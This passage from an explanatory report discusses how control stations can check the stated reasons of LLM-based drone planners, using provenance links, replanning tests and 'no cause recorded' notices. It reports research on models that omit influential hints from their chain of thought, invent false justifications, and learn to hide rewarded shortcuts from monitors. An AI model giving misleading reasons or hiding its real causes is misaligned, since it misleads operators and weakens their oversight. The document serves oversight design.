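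Neither Sautenkov and colleagues nor Merritt and colleagues report comparing a stated reason with the actual cause. The usual measures wouldn't show a mismatch either, because software could do well on all of them and still give false reasons. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), for example, has an operator confirm a plan for three drones and measures mission success, plan quality, operator workload and how well the system copes with surprises.

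### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It would be easy to show a few lines of this beside the play. The written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the model, even though it comes before the action and so looks more like a record than an explanation composed afterwards.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested in April 2025 whether models give the real reasons for their answers. They gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints.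 The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

Leaving out a hint is less serious than inventing an argument. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when those steps don't name it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of accuracy. The 25% and 39% are therefore poor estimates of how often the reasoning is honest overall, but they show that an operator can't rule out a cause just because the model didn't mention it.

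Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise the shortcuts a model discusses in its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Someone reading only the reasoning would then think the model's behaviour had improved. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) warns that such accidental training at Anthropic could have made its models' reasoning misleading. Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that check their reasoning, according to a company safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

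None of these models was tasking drones, and a model has less incentive to hide why it set up a relay than to hide a shortcut it has learned not to mention. But developers could unintentionally create a similar incentive by training a drone planner to write reasons that operators approve of. The planner might then learn to mention the failing link and leave out that it always picks the first drone on the list.

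Whether operators can check the stated reason depends largely on whether the language model chose the play or only described it. If the plan monitor requests the relay and a language model turns the record into a sentence, the real cause is in the record, and anyone can compare the sentence with it. If the model itself decides to send the relay, the record may contain only the model's input and output.

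### Tying each sentence to the record

One remedy is to make the explainer attach an entry from the provenance record to every sentence. A simple program then checks that the entry exists, contains the same facts and lies on the path that led to the play. For the relay, the result might look like this:

| Sentence | Entry in the record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-42 will lose radio contact in 3 minutes | COMPACT's range alert | Facts match, and the alert led to the play |
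| A storm is weakening the signal | Weather report | The report exists, but has no link to the play |
| The boat is probably smuggling | None | Delete the sentence |

This check catches invented statements and mismatched numbers with little effort, and the station can run it before the operator sees anything. It can't detect a false entry, such as a range alert based on the wrong mast position. It also can't detect omissions, because an explanation made entirely of true, linked sentences may leave out the low battery that determined which drone was chosen.

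The check is much weaker for a planner built on a language model. Suppose the model receives the last 200 messages from the hub and then requests a relay. A PROV graph would list all 200 as inputs to the request without showing which ones the model relied on, so the weather report would pass the check as easily as the range alert.

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and Guha, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot that explains how another program learned to define a category, such as actors who have won an Oscar, from examples. The chatbot adds the provenance (the sources of the examples and how a program extracted them) to each question before passing it to a language model. The user builds up an explanation by asking follow-up questions about whichever part is unclear. An operator could use the same approach to ask about the range alert, and then about the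 mast position behind it.

Kalo and Guha tested the chatbot with language models playing six kinds of user, including a business strategist and a sceptic about data. Each conversation lasted three turns. Another language model scored the conversations out of 5, and the averages for correctness ranged from 4.2 to 5.0. Transparency, which covered whether the chatbot made its reasoning clear or pointed out uncertainties, averaged lower, from 3.4 to 4.0.

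These results are encouraging for a first version, but no people took part, and a model acting as judge may accept the same plausible mistakes as the model it is judging. The prototype also mixes the record with the language model's general knowledge. That helps when the user needs a technical term explained, but for a relay, it could put "drones often lose contact in storms" next to a fact about Falcon-42, and the operator would have trouble telling which came from the record. A station could show the two in different styles if it tracked the source of each sentence.

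If another language model checks the reasons, it may miss more problems when it also reads the planner's full reasoning. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra, another of OpenAI's models. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or say how many cases there were. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems. Still, a checker for drone plays should probably compare the stated reason with the record before it reads the planner's full reasoning.

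### Changing the supposed cause

A stronger test is to remove the stated cause and plan again. If the station reports that the relay started because Falcon-42 was about to lose contact, the software can run the planner on the same situation with Falcon-42 in range. If the planner still requests a relay, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. This resembles the replanning used to answer a contrastive question, except that it changes the facts and lets the planner choose the action.

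The test needs the same planner in the same state. Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024), in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, warn that explanations can mislead when nobody can reproduce the original output, for example because developers have updated the model or because its output depends partly on chance. Their software records every calculation as a model runs. To test an input, it changes that input in the recording and recalculates only the steps that depend on it, which was up to 100,000 times faster than repeating the whole calculation. They demonstrated it on models far simpler than a language model, such as a small neural network for credit scoring.

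In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had language models control a drone swarm without human intervention during the mission. They note that identical inputs may produce different behaviour. Suppose a model requests a relay in 90% of runs, whether or not the range alert is there. A single run without the alert has a 10% chance of producing no relay, which would make the alert look like the cause.

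The remedy is to repeat the runs. If the model requests a relay in 18 of 20 runs with the alert and 17 of 20 without it, the alert makes little difference. If the numbers are 18 and 2, it matters a lot. But even at 20 seconds each, 40 consecutive runs take more than 13 minutes, and the operator has 30 seconds to swap the drones. Developers can use this test before a mission and reviewers afterwards.

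Replanning can also give the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes. If the range alert and a separate report of a weakening signal would each trigger the relay, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to have mattered. Removing both solves this, but somebody has to think of the second one, because the test can't find a cause that nobody has suggested. A team that tested the effect of range alerts a hundred times would not discover that the model always picks the first drone on the list unless they also shuffled the list.

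The changed situation also has to make sense. If the software deletes the alert but leaves Falcon-42 close to the limit of its range, a language model may infer the danger from that position and request the relay anyway. The test would then suggest that the alert had no influence, even though the underlying reason was the coming loss of contact, as the station had reported.

### When the record has no cause

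When the record doesn't include a cause, the station should show that plainly. "Relay requested by plan monitor 20 seconds ago; no cause recorded" is more useful than a plausible guess, because the operator knows where to start looking and that nobody has confirmed the need for the relay. A fixed rule should produce this message, since a language model may make up the missing cause.

Kalo and Guha's chatbot shows how easily this can happen. A simulated user asked how the definition of an Oscar-winning actor applied to an actor who had won for something other than acting. The chatbot correctly answered that the record had no information about this, but then suggested that the definition was mainly about acting awards. The suggestion was reasonable and clearly worded as an inference, but a hurried operator at a control station might remember only a suggestion like this and forget that the record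 had no information.

A "no cause recorded" notice can't show why the cause is missing. The planner may have acted on something it never published, or the recorder may have lost a message. The notice also won't appear if the recorder has attached the relay to the wrong alert, because the software then displays the wrong cause with no sign of doubt. If half of all plays came with the notice, operators would soon stop reading it, so developers should count these notices and treat frequent ones as a fault to repair. In the meantime, a working agreement could require approval for any play without a recorded cause, which would keep the drone at the fence until the operator had looked at Falcon-42.
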